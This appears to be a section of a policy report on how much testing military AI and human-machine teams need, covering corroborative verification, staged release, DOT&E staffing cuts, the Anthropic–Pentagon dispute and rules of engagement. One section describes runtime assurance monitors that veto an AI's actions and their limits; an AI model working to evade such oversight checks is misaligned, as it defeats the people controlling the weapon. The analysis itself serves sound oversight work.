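The evidence in an assurance case is more convincing when different methods agree. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied a robot that hands objects to a factory worker. They checked every possible case in a simplified model by mathematical proof, sampled more realistic cases in simulation, and ran a small number of experiments with a real robot. When the results disagreed, they looked for the mistake and corrected the model or the requirement. Results from Wingman's simulator would have been weak evidence in such a comparison, because the simulator included the aiming software that the real vehicle lacked and had a different gun control.

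A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and a bad one can still be persuasive. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently compiled a safety case for the Nimrod, but it missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

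Independent reviewers whose job is to find defeaters would reduce this risk, though not if they share the writers' assumptions. Using numbers wherever tests can supply them would also help. A reviewer who reads that "crews fired at the wrong target in none of 299 engagements" can ask which crews and which engagements, whereas "crews rarely fire at the wrong target" is hard to dispute.

### Release in stages

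Testing can continue after a system enters service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon copy leading companies, which release a basic version of a product, collect users' complaints and improve the product in repeated cycles. It also recommends that testers join a programme early and have access to digital twins, virtual copies of a system on which they can test changes. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies required iterative testing mainly for software programmes, and not for the two acquisition routes on which the Pentagon spends the most. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

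These recommendations are mainly about speed. A staged release also needs a rule for deciding when a system is ready for wider use. An army might give the robot to one company of soldiers for three months, then give it to more companies only if inspectors find no wrong targets in 299 randomly chosen recordings of engagements. The rule should also specify what would make the army take the robot back, because otherwise a staged release only slows down fielding.

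The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time to estimate when a system will be good enough. Such growth curves can mislead when conditions change. In Wingman, for example, the soldiers' scores without ammunition rose from 519 to 672 and then levelled off near 680, almost perfect. The crew scored 563 with live ammunition on 25 October, although extending the curve would have predicted a score near 680.

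A standard would also need to cover how much testing to repeat after an update. If developers keep safety-critical code separate from the rest, a change to the map display, say, needs only a short test. This works only if the other code cannot affect safety, and on Wingman even a display could do so if it froze while the gunner was aiming. Porter and colleagues would prefer that nobody built machines that keep learning in service, but they propose three levels of recertification for any that are built. Units would regularly run simple checks of critical behaviour, an expert at battalion level would run more detailed ones less often, and the programme would periodically bring every machine back to a formally tested version.

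Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects some updates to arrive within hours or days during a war, too fast for a central test facility. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he told the CNAS audience units might need their own qualified AI testers. Testing within units would be quick, but a unit in combat has little time to test and strong reasons to want the new version to pass.

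Critics can fairly object that a staged release uses soldiers and civilians as test subjects. The answer depends on what the system is allowed to do in the first stage. If the robot only scouts, a failure will usually mean losing a vehicle, and the army learns something it could not have learned on a range. This answer doesn't work for a system whose errors stay hidden, unless inspectors check random recordings instead of waiting for users to report mistakes.

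### A simple monitor with a veto

Runtime assurance uses a simple, verified monitor that intervenes when the AI is about to break a rule. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy and recommends it especially for tests, because it lets testers try riskier things. The US Air Force has developed such software to take over an aircraft if the AI enters forbidden conditions.

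On Wingman, a monitor could cut power to the firing mechanism unless the gunner was holding the trigger, the radio link worked, the barrel pointed inside a permitted arc and the vehicle was stationary. It would have been a second way to stop the gun that kept firing, as long as it did not depend on the faulty part. It could also do the job of the wheel chocks.

A monitor reduces the retesting needed after an update because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. Engineers could replace the target-tracking software without losing their evidence that the gun can't fire outside the arc. They would still need to test whether crews using the new software shoot at the right targets.

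However, a monitor can't enforce a rule that engineers can't state exactly, such as never shooting a civilian, and it could also stop the gun at the wrong moment. If an enemy jams the radio during an ambush, a robot that needs a link to fire can't protect the soldiers behind it. These problems limit how much testing a monitor can replace, but they are no reason to leave it out. An army can decide for each rule whether an unwanted shot or a failure to fire would be worse, and testers can count how often the monitor blocks a shot it should have allowed. The remaining tests can then concentrate on target identification, where human judgement matters most.

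### How civil regulators choose

Civil aviation regulators accept compliance with a standard called DO-178C instead of expecting developers to show by testing that software meets their one-in-a-billion target. The standard sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have and requires more work for the more serious categories. Developers must meet 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software whose failure would have only a minor effect.

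This works only if the sorting is right. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had a threshold and a detailed process, but both relied on an untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

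Medical regulators sometimes set numerical thresholds that a trial can feasibly test. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Before the trial, its developers and the FDA decided that it had to detect more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of patients without the disease. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, with ordinary clinic staff taking the eye pictures. The FDA also lets makers of medical AI agree with it in advance on which updates they may make, how they will test them and what result is good enough. Updates that stay within the plan don't need a new application.

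ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, is closer to what the Pentagon's researchers propose. It requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what they should be.

An armed force could copy much of this, but it has two problems that hospitals and airlines mostly don't. The first is that an enemy that learns how a robot recognises vehicles can disguise its own, whereas the signs of diabetes don't change in response to the camera used to detect them.

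The other problem is a shortage of operational data. Clinics see patients every day and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can find out fairly soon whether a product performs as its tests predicted. Armies may go years without fighting the kind of battle they bought a robot for. Even when they do, they may never learn who was in a building they attacked. Civil methods are therefore more useful for deciding what to write down before a trial than for setting the level of performance a weapon must reach.

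### The case against a general standard

Systems differ so much that a single rule would not make sense for many of them. Wallin told the launch audience that he worried about the Pentagon "lumping everything together", because software for personnel offices needs very different tests from a weapon. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the department use the features that make AI systems hard to test to identify which ones need special attention, since a broad definition of AI would also include old, well-understood automation. It also recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising their measures together as missions change.

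People can meet a threshold without improving the system by choosing easy conditions or by changing what counts as a trial. In the soldiers' first live run with Wingman, the crew didn't fire in three of the seven engagements and qualified in three of the other four. The success rate is 43% if the engagements without a shot count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. There may be good reasons to exclude them, but people who choose the rule after seeing the scores will tend to favour the one that helps the system pass.

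The most serious objection is that delay leads to deaths. GAO found that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability. Suppose a robot would save one soldier's life every two months. Six more months of testing would then lead to three deaths. Suppose also that the extra tests would certainly find a hidden fault that would kill ten people. If there is a 20% chance that the robot has this fault, the tests save two lives on average, so the army should field the robot now. If the chance is 50%, they save five on average, and the army should wait.

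People often blame testing for delays that it only reveals. GAO describes it as the "canary in the coal mine", because tests tend to expose the unrealistic plans that programmes began with. If the robot's gun doesn't stop when it should, cancelling the test won't fix it. But some tests do take too long for what they find, and the arithmetic shows that it is sometimes sensible for an army to accept less evidence.

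### A common procedure

These objections are convincing against requiring the same amount of testing for every system, since the right amount in the example depends on the chance of a fault and the number of soldiers at risk. They are much weaker against a common procedure for choosing the amount. A personnel program and an armed robot can go through the same steps and end up with very different amounts of testing, as different pieces of aircraft software do under DO-178C.

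For Wingman, such a procedure would require the programme to write down the following before the first trial:

- the harms that matter, including those that would follow from a crew's mistake
- the highest acceptable rate for each harm, the confidence level, and the reasons for both, including what a delay would cost
- what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure, so that nobody can decide later to leave out the engagements without a shot
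- how many crews will take part, and with how much training
- which claims will rest on proof, simulation or a monitor instead of live trials
- which updates or changes in the enemy's behaviour will require new tests

Most of the designs fit into these steps. The human baseline is one way to justify a rate, the licences divide the work into tasks, and the assurance case organises the argument. Kapusta and colleagues' framework comes closest to such a procedure, but it requires only that developers set criteria of some kind, so they could follow it and still write "an adequate number of representative crews". A standard would have to require an actual number, or an explanation of why no number is possible.

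A careless programme could still pick a lenient rate and justify it poorly, but reviewers would have something specific to reject. They could also compare programmes, which is difficult now because each describes its risks in its own terms. If one armed robot needed 299 engagements and a very similar one needed 59, someone would have to explain the difference.

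## Who decides that testing has been sufficient?

In the United States, no single official decides that a human-machine team has been tested enough. Several people make narrower decisions, such as whether a test plan is adequate, whether production can begin or whether a unit will use the system tomorrow. The last column of this table is a judgement about the pressures of each job.

| Who | What they can block | Main pressures |
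|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Entry into a test, by declaring the system unready | Cost and schedule |
| Service's operational test agency | Nothing directly, though a bad report makes approval hard to defend | Its reputation for accuracy, and the wishes of the service it belongs to |
| DOT&E | Operational tests of programmes it oversees, by rejecting the plan | Blame for missed faults, with little credit for speed |
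| CDAO | Little, because its testing role is advisory | Getting AI into use quickly |
| Acquisition authority | Production, and each new phase of development | Delivering on time and within budget |
| Senior officials under Directive 3000.09 | Certain autonomous weapons | The Secretary's priorities, and fear of a public disaster |
| Receiving commander | Use by their own units | The current mission |
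| Congress | Money and, by passing a law, almost anything else | Voters, and jobs in members' districts |

The acquisition authority, usually a senior official in the service that wants the system, approves a programme's move from one phase to the next. The commander has the clearest interest in a system that works, but may see only a summary of the test results.

For major programmes, the law comes close to letting DOT&E decide whether testing is sufficient. The director must approve the operational test plan as adequate before the tests start. Afterwards the director tells the Secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The programme can't move beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. But the law doesn't define "adequate", so two directors could demand different numbers of trials for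 the same aircraft.

This rule also controls production more than use. Marine F-35s made their first air strike in Afghanistan in September 2018, more than two months before the aircraft's formal operational testing began. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s.

An unfavourable report doesn't stop a weapon by itself, but it can persuade someone with the power to cancel it. In 1985 the Defense Secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, after poor results in operational tests, although the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

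This rule will never apply to many human-machine teams because they are too cheap. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), a programme counts as major if it needs more than $525 million for research, development and testing or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A service could buy 61,000 drones at $50,000 each without reaching the procurement threshold. DOT&E can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but only if it has the staff.

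### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

GAO examined the results in a June 2026 study, separate from its later survey of AI projects. Military Times reports that staffing had partly recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the original posts were filled, so fewer people were lost than posts.

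DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts explain only part of this drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, the office had almost four programmes per authorised civilian post, up from about two. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Ending the support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

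One of the two directorates that disappeared had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It seems like the natural office to write the promised update to the AI testing manual, which excluded generative AI when DOT&E issued it.

Oversight is thinnest for programmes on the "middle tier" route, which lets the services prototype and field equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. Its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, the latter of which involve firing real munitions to see what a weapon can destroy or survive.

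GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audit ended about a year after the staff cuts began, and few new weapons go from testing to combat that quickly. An office with fewer people is also less likely to document a fault. Still, nobody has shown that the cuts have harmed anyone, and critics who call them reckless are predicting harm.

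The cuts also show a weakness in DOT&E's independence. The director reports to both Congress and the Secretary, but the Secretary controls the office's staff. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported from unnamed sources that the order, which eliminated most of the office's posts, was partly a response to DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile-defence project favoured by the President. Hegseth said the reason was efficiency.

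### Why speed might reduce risk

Hegseth summarised his wider acquisition reforms in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that works badly, and operational risk is the chance that troops die or lose because of the equipment they have. A unit that waits two years for a thoroughly tested counter-drone system must meanwhile use whatever it already has, which may be much worse.

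His AI strategy of January 2026 applies this idea to software. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum lists testing and certification, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, as possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. In remarks carried by Air University, Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

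The strategy still includes testing. It calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators in days instead of years, and one of its seven leading projects is meant to improve simulation. The argument for experiments in the field is stronger for human-machine teams than for missiles, because testers on a range rarely have more than a few crews, while a system in general use soon has hundreds, with the variety in training and ability that a small test lacks.

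But those crews provide evidence only if somebody records their mistakes. The strategy requires the CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. It includes no measure of how often operators catch the machine's errors. Heavy use could mean that a tool is good or that its users trust it too much. The measures also affect the CDAO's incentives, because it advises programmes on how to test AI and now has to rank their projects by speed and impact.

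The most demanding target is for the newest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If testers start on the first day and run 50 trials a week, as in the earlier example, they can finish about 214. If all of them succeed, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 98.6%. If ten crews share the trials, and each crew's results resemble one another as much as in the earlier table, the 214 trials provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the minimum success rate falls to about 93%. That could be enough for software that drafts supply requests, but probably not for software that proposes targets.

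### What the board can waive

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and is overseen by the under secretary for research. The board can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one set by department policy rather than by an act of Congress.

The board therefore can't excuse a major programme from the operational testing that the law requires. But Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive the manual's rules on independent test data and on evaluating the human-machine team. It might also be able to waive the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, though the strategy mentions neither document. The less a system costs, the more of its testing is required only by policy, so the board could waive more of the testing for a cheap drone or a targeting program than for a fighter aircraft.

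No public list of the board's waivers appears to exist. The board may have only removed duplicate paperwork, and some testing rules probably should be dropped. But if nobody outside the department can see a waiver, Congress and allied forces cannot tell whether a team skipped a form or a trial.

The strategy set a deadline of July 2026 for each of its seven projects to give a first demonstration to its users. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status, though it had launched one of them, the Agent Network, in June. The delay doesn't show whether testing was the obstacle, but it suggests that removing requirements may not be enough to make an AI project fast.

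### The June memorandum

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 tells the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, so that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and leaves others to decide what level of performance to require.

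The most relevant order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standardised methods for testing national security AI. The Pentagon was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and computer security. The memorandum mentions neither DOT&E nor the CDAO. An NSA method might be very good at finding ways to hack a model but worse at testing whether a tired analyst notices the model's mistakes.

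No published version of these methods is known. The agencies may have submitted them on time, since the memorandum allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to assurance. Their objection seems fair, because however good a method is, somebody must have the authority to say that a programme hasn't followed it.

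### The case for independent testers

Two former directors of DOT&E, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), make the main professional case against the cuts in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They argue that demonstrations and contractors' reports can make a system look ready when it isn't, and that independent tests have repeatedly found serious flaws that others missed. They want far more automation in testing, but warn that the department is removing experienced people before reliable tools exist to replace them. They also think no algorithm should certify a weapon without human judgement.

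They claim that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They offer no data for this, and they are obviously attached to the office they ran. The West Point experiment provides some support, since cadets deferred more to an adviser described as well tested, but they were responding only to the description. A department that wanted quick adoption could get much of the benefit by announcing that a system had passed its tests, whether or not the tests were any good. This is a reason to have someone outside the programme decide when to make that announcement.

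Independence also matters to a Secretary who sincerely wants to take more risk. Suppose Hegseth is willing to field a drone that identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time, because the alternative is correct only 70% of the time. He needs to know that the drone's figure is 90% and not 65%. The programme manager and the manufacturer both have a reason to give him the higher number. An independent tester would give him more trustworthy numbers and still leave the decision to him.

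Democratic Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". In August 2026, two other Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and explain what analysis supported them. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), notes that Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

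They also complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal and the demand for answers. Even old reports on fighter aircraft are relevant to AI, because they let outsiders compare what testers found with what officials decided. Without them, the public would find it harder to learn that a Secretary had overruled a bad result.

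### Bringing testers in earlier

The Defense Science Board agrees with part of each side's argument. It found in 2024 that the Pentagon's system of formal reviews at fixed milestones works poorly for software. At the Air Force's Air Operations Center, which plans and directs air campaigns, developers were continuously building and testing new functions and could have delivered them much sooner than the reviews allowed. So Hegseth's complaint about slow procedures had support from the department's own advisers before he took office.

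The board instead wants testing to begin before a programme formally starts and to continue after troops receive the system, with data from training and operations going back to the developers. Testers who learn about a wingman only when it is finished can do little except pass or fail it. If they join at the design stage, they can ask for a recording of every target the machine proposes and every one the pilot rejects, which is easier to build in early than to add later.

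Starting early could make testers somewhat less independent, because people who helped shape a design may be reluctant to criticise it. The board would address this by keeping two groups of testers. Developmental testers work closely with the programme, while operational testers say early what evidence they will need and evaluate the result later.

The board also considered putting both kinds of testing under the oversight of one new director, or moving DOT&E's work to the under secretary for research. It expected neither change to make testing faster, thought both would sacrifice independence, and advised keeping the existing structure. It did not consider a cut as large as the one Hegseth ordered the next year. Its advice that testers join programmes earlier and stay longer would be hard to follow with so few people, because it takes more of each tester's time.

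Some delays have little to do with caution. A programme waiting for a test range, for example, would not get one sooner if its paperwork were waived. The board reported a construction backlog of about $6.5 billion at the main ranges, which would take 65 years to clear with funding of around $100 million a year.

### What Congress has done

The Barrier Removal Board can waive policy but not statute, so anyone who wants a testing requirement to last has good reason to put it into law. Congress usually does this through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members in October 2026 to use the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

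Congress had already responded to the cuts through the 2026 act, which is law. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties, including support from research centers such as IDA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* reports that the act also gave the director more authority, alongside reforms meant to speed up purchasing. Warren and Norcross contend that the department isn't meeting the resource requirement. Congress separately ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of a spending law. The department hadn't delivered it by May 2026.

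The House passed its first version of the 2027 act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December, when Congress had yet to vote on it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*).

Several sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern testing. Section 212 covers DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. An earlier House bill, listed by Bill Sponsor, also had a section on the deputy directors, but its title didn't mention the reports, so the House probably added them in response to the reports' removal. Section 217 covers a repository for test data, and section 218 covers an alternative testing route for certain programmes.

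These subjects overlap with three questions GAO put to Congress in June: whether DOT&E's existing authority over its staffing and types of leadership position was enough for the oversight Congress expects, whether the department needed help to develop its own store of test data, and whether oversight of middle-tier programmes needed explicit requirements. The titles of the bill's testing sections cover the first two questions but not the third, which matters most for quickly fielded AI.

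Congress can also intervene in a single case. Section 238 would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7, the Air Force's new training jet, pending testing and corrective actions. Legislators would then be deciding directly that a system isn't ready for a particular group of users. They can do this for an aircraft whose problems are well known, but could hardly do it for every update to a targeting program.

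A law that fixed the number of trials would also become outdated. Congress could more usefully require each programme to state its acceptable error rate in advance, and require the department to report every testing waiver to the armed services committees. A law from December 2023 provides a precedent, as it requires the Secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. A determined Secretary could still accept a weak result, but people who control the budget would see the decision.

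### Can a supplier refuse?

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the military use of its product, Claude, partly because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough. Its $200 million Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The January strategy then called for contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

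Anthropic said that current frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said the department had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

The Pentagon's position was that the law, not a company, should set the limits on its use of Anthropic's model. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. "Allow the Pentagon to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes," he wrote, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Fortune (2026) reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with a "God complex"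 who wanted to control the military personally.

The two sides therefore disagreed less about what to do with Claude that month than about who could rule out future uses. The department's best argument is that elected leaders, unlike a company, answer for the use of force. A commander also can't plan an operation around software if the supplier might object halfway through. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. It also required agencies, as far as the law allows and subject to temporary waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

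The company's best argument is that it knows its model better than the customer does and has seen it fail in many other uses. It also gave up revenue by refusing, which makes its doubts more credible than a supplier's usual assurances. But the company gave no error rate in its public statement, and "not reliable enough" is as vague as "sufficient confidence" in the Pentagon's directive. Neither side proposed a test result that would have settled the matter.

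In March the Pentagon formally labelled Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal. Anthropic challenged two separate designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority in the 2–1 decision said the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

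Neither ruling was about whether Claude had passed enough tests. For now, a supplier can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon can respond by excluding its products, at least under the law the appeals court considered.

Anthropic's restriction would also have done little for most human-machine teams, because it concerned weapons that take people out of the decision entirely. In Maven, a person still approved each target, and the restriction didn't address how often that person would catch a mistake. A supplier could help more by stating the limits of its evidence, much as a gun's manufacturer specifies the ammunition and temperatures it has tested. The armed force could still go beyond those limits, but an official would have to sign for it.

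## How do deployment and rules of engagement depend on test results?

A team can be fit for use on an open road at noon but not in a town at midnight, so the official who releases it usually sets limits on its use instead of giving a plain yes or no. The official bases these limits on the operating envelope established by the tests. Commanders and their lawyers then turn the limits into rules about place, time, type of target and who must approve.

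Orders lose some of the precision of the test results, because even a well-supported limit is of little use if soldiers can't apply it on the spot. For example, testers may have measured visibility in metres, but a crew has no instrument for that, so the order might tell them to ignore the machine's labels once they can no longer see a certain water tower.

Armed forces have long restricted where they use a weapon to make up for what it can't recognise. The ICRC (2026) notes that autonomous weapons already attack things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. If a gun fires only at objects approaching a warship at twice the speed of sound, the force using it needs little evidence that it can recognise a civilian vehicle. But the ICRC also sees armed forces loosening these limits. Each time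 a force drops a limit, it needs test evidence that wasn't necessary while the limit applied.

### A gun crew by day and by night

In an invented example, a gun crew guards a road with an AI aid that labels vehicles as enemy or not. In each trial, one vehicle appears and the crew decides what it is with the aid's help. The crew is right in all 59 daytime trials and in 11 of the 12 night trials. In the other night trial, it mistakes a farm lorry for a troop carrier.

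By the zero-failure rule, the day trials support a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Allowing for one failure takes a slightly longer calculation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of at most one failure in 12 trials is:

p¹² + 12 × p¹¹ × (1 − p)

This falls to 5% when p is about 66%, so 66% is the most that the night trials support at the same confidence.

The crew was right in 92% of its night trials. Two in three is only the lower limit on its accuracy after dark, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of 99.6%. The trials don't show that darkness causes errors. Because 12 of the 71 trials took place at night, a single error would have had about a one in six chance of falling then even if light made no difference. The night rules should be stricter mainly because testers know so little about how the crew performs at night.

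An army might write these rules:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The whole road, out to the longest range in the trials | Only the 1 km stretch past the last farm |
| Time | From an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset | All other hours, including dusk, when nobody ran a trial |
| Target | Any vehicle that the aid and the gunner both call enemy | Only armoured vehicles |
| Who approves | The gun's own commander | A company officer, who checks with a drone camera |
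| Time from sighting to firing | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

The crew could deal with up to 180 vehicles an hour by day and only 30 by night. At night, a vehicle driving at 36 km/h crosses the permitted stretch in 100 seconds and is gone 20 seconds before the officer's permission arrives. One rehearsal would reveal that two sensible limits together come close to a ban on shooting at moving vehicles at night, which nobody chose.

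The army could regain some speed by testing more. With 81 further night trials and no new failure, the night figure would also reach 95%, and the crew could use the daytime rules around the clock. Alternatively, the army could keep the officer and test how well the officer catches the crew's mistakes. If the crew is wrong 34% of the time, the highest rate consistent with the trials, the officer has to catch about 85% of its mistakes to reduce the error rate to 5%. The army could show this by planting 19 mistakes, provided the officer catches them all, which takes far less testing than 81 night trials.

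The route that needs less testing gives a weaker result. Both figures have to hold, so confidence in the combined claim may be as low as 90%. The officer also sees only the vehicles the crew wants to shoot, so can't correct the crew when it lets an enemy through. All of these figures describe only one crew and one officer.

### Why the rules need testing too

A new rule changes how people behave, so a gunner who knows that an officer will check every night target may look less carefully himself. If his error rate doubles from 10% to 20% and the officer catches 85% of his errors, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1.5% to 3%. Neither testing the crew without the officer nor testing the officer on planted mistakes would reveal this.

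Rules can also interact with a machine's settings, as the standby rule did with Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. An army that certifies systems task by task could treat "fire at night with an officer's approval" as a separate task and test the whole procedure, including the radio call.

### Rules of engagement in practice

*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, describes the American system. Standing rules from 2005, still current when the chapter appeared, apply to operations abroad, and commanders add measures for particular missions. The rules combine law, policy and tactics, and they can be stricter than the law of war but not looser.

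The fullest public guide for other countries is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which offers a menu of numbered rules with blanks for places, weapons and persons. A higher commander can "retain" a rule, which keeps it inactive until that commander activates it for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. The hypothetical night rule could work this way, with the company officer holding the permission.

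Under the existing menu of rules of engagement, a force may use artillery fire that somebody observes unless a rule forbids it, but needs explicit authority for unobserved fire. Requiring more permission when a crew has less test evidence would extend the same idea.

Testers can't foresee every gap in the rules of engagement, so how the rules treat situations they don't mention is important for AI. Under the Sanremo approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for a measure the rules don't address, apart from self-defence. Under the American approach, the President, the Secretary and senior commanders reserve certain weapons and tactics, but a commander may generally use any other available weapon unless a rule restricts it. If the rules don't mention an untested condition, the commander may therefore generally use the weapon in that condition. An American commander who notices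 the gap can add a restriction, but must report it up the chain to the Secretary if it narrows rules that the Secretary approved.

#### Self-defence

Limits written for a mission don't affect an American unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Soldiers at any level may judge that an attack is imminent. So if a lorry speeds towards the gun at night, the gun's commander can decide that it is attacking and fire without calling the officer. He may decide this because the aid has labelled the lorry a "troop carrier".

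The approval rule therefore stops applying just when the crew has the least time and the evidence about the aid is weakest. Redrafting the rule wouldn't help much, but the army could include sudden night attacks in the trials or set the aid to show a picture without a label after dark. Allies would add a further complication, since Cole and colleagues report that some nations treat unit self-defence as a duty and others only as a right, and that some let higher commanders limit it.

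#### Weapons control status

Air defence units also use a setting called the weapons control status, which a commander can change quickly by radio for one area or one kind of target. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

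Each weapons control status makes a different test result important. The dangerous error is calling an airliner hostile under weapons tight, and failing to recognise a friend under weapons free. An aid that rarely calls anything hostile by mistake could still be poor at recognising friends, so a commander can't judge which status is safe from a single figure for "identification accuracy". The commander also has to decide whether the machine's label counts as identification. For the invented crew, it might count by day but not by night.

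### Can these rules handle AI?

In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggests that rules of engagement could set a zone or a list of tasks for an AI system and specify whether a human controls it directly or only supervises. They could also require an operator to consult a superior in any situation for which the system has not been tested. This last idea is attractive, but the operator has to recognise that the situation is new, and a machine may mislabel an unfamiliar vehicle with complete confidence.

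Experts who tried to draft such rules were less confident. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) reports on a workshop in The Hague where lawyers, officers and engineers wrote instructions for a fictional system. The participants concluded that rules of engagement remain fundamental but AI may also need flexible directives written for each context. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the classic rules can accommodate AI but may eventually have to address particular weapons instead of the people who operate them.

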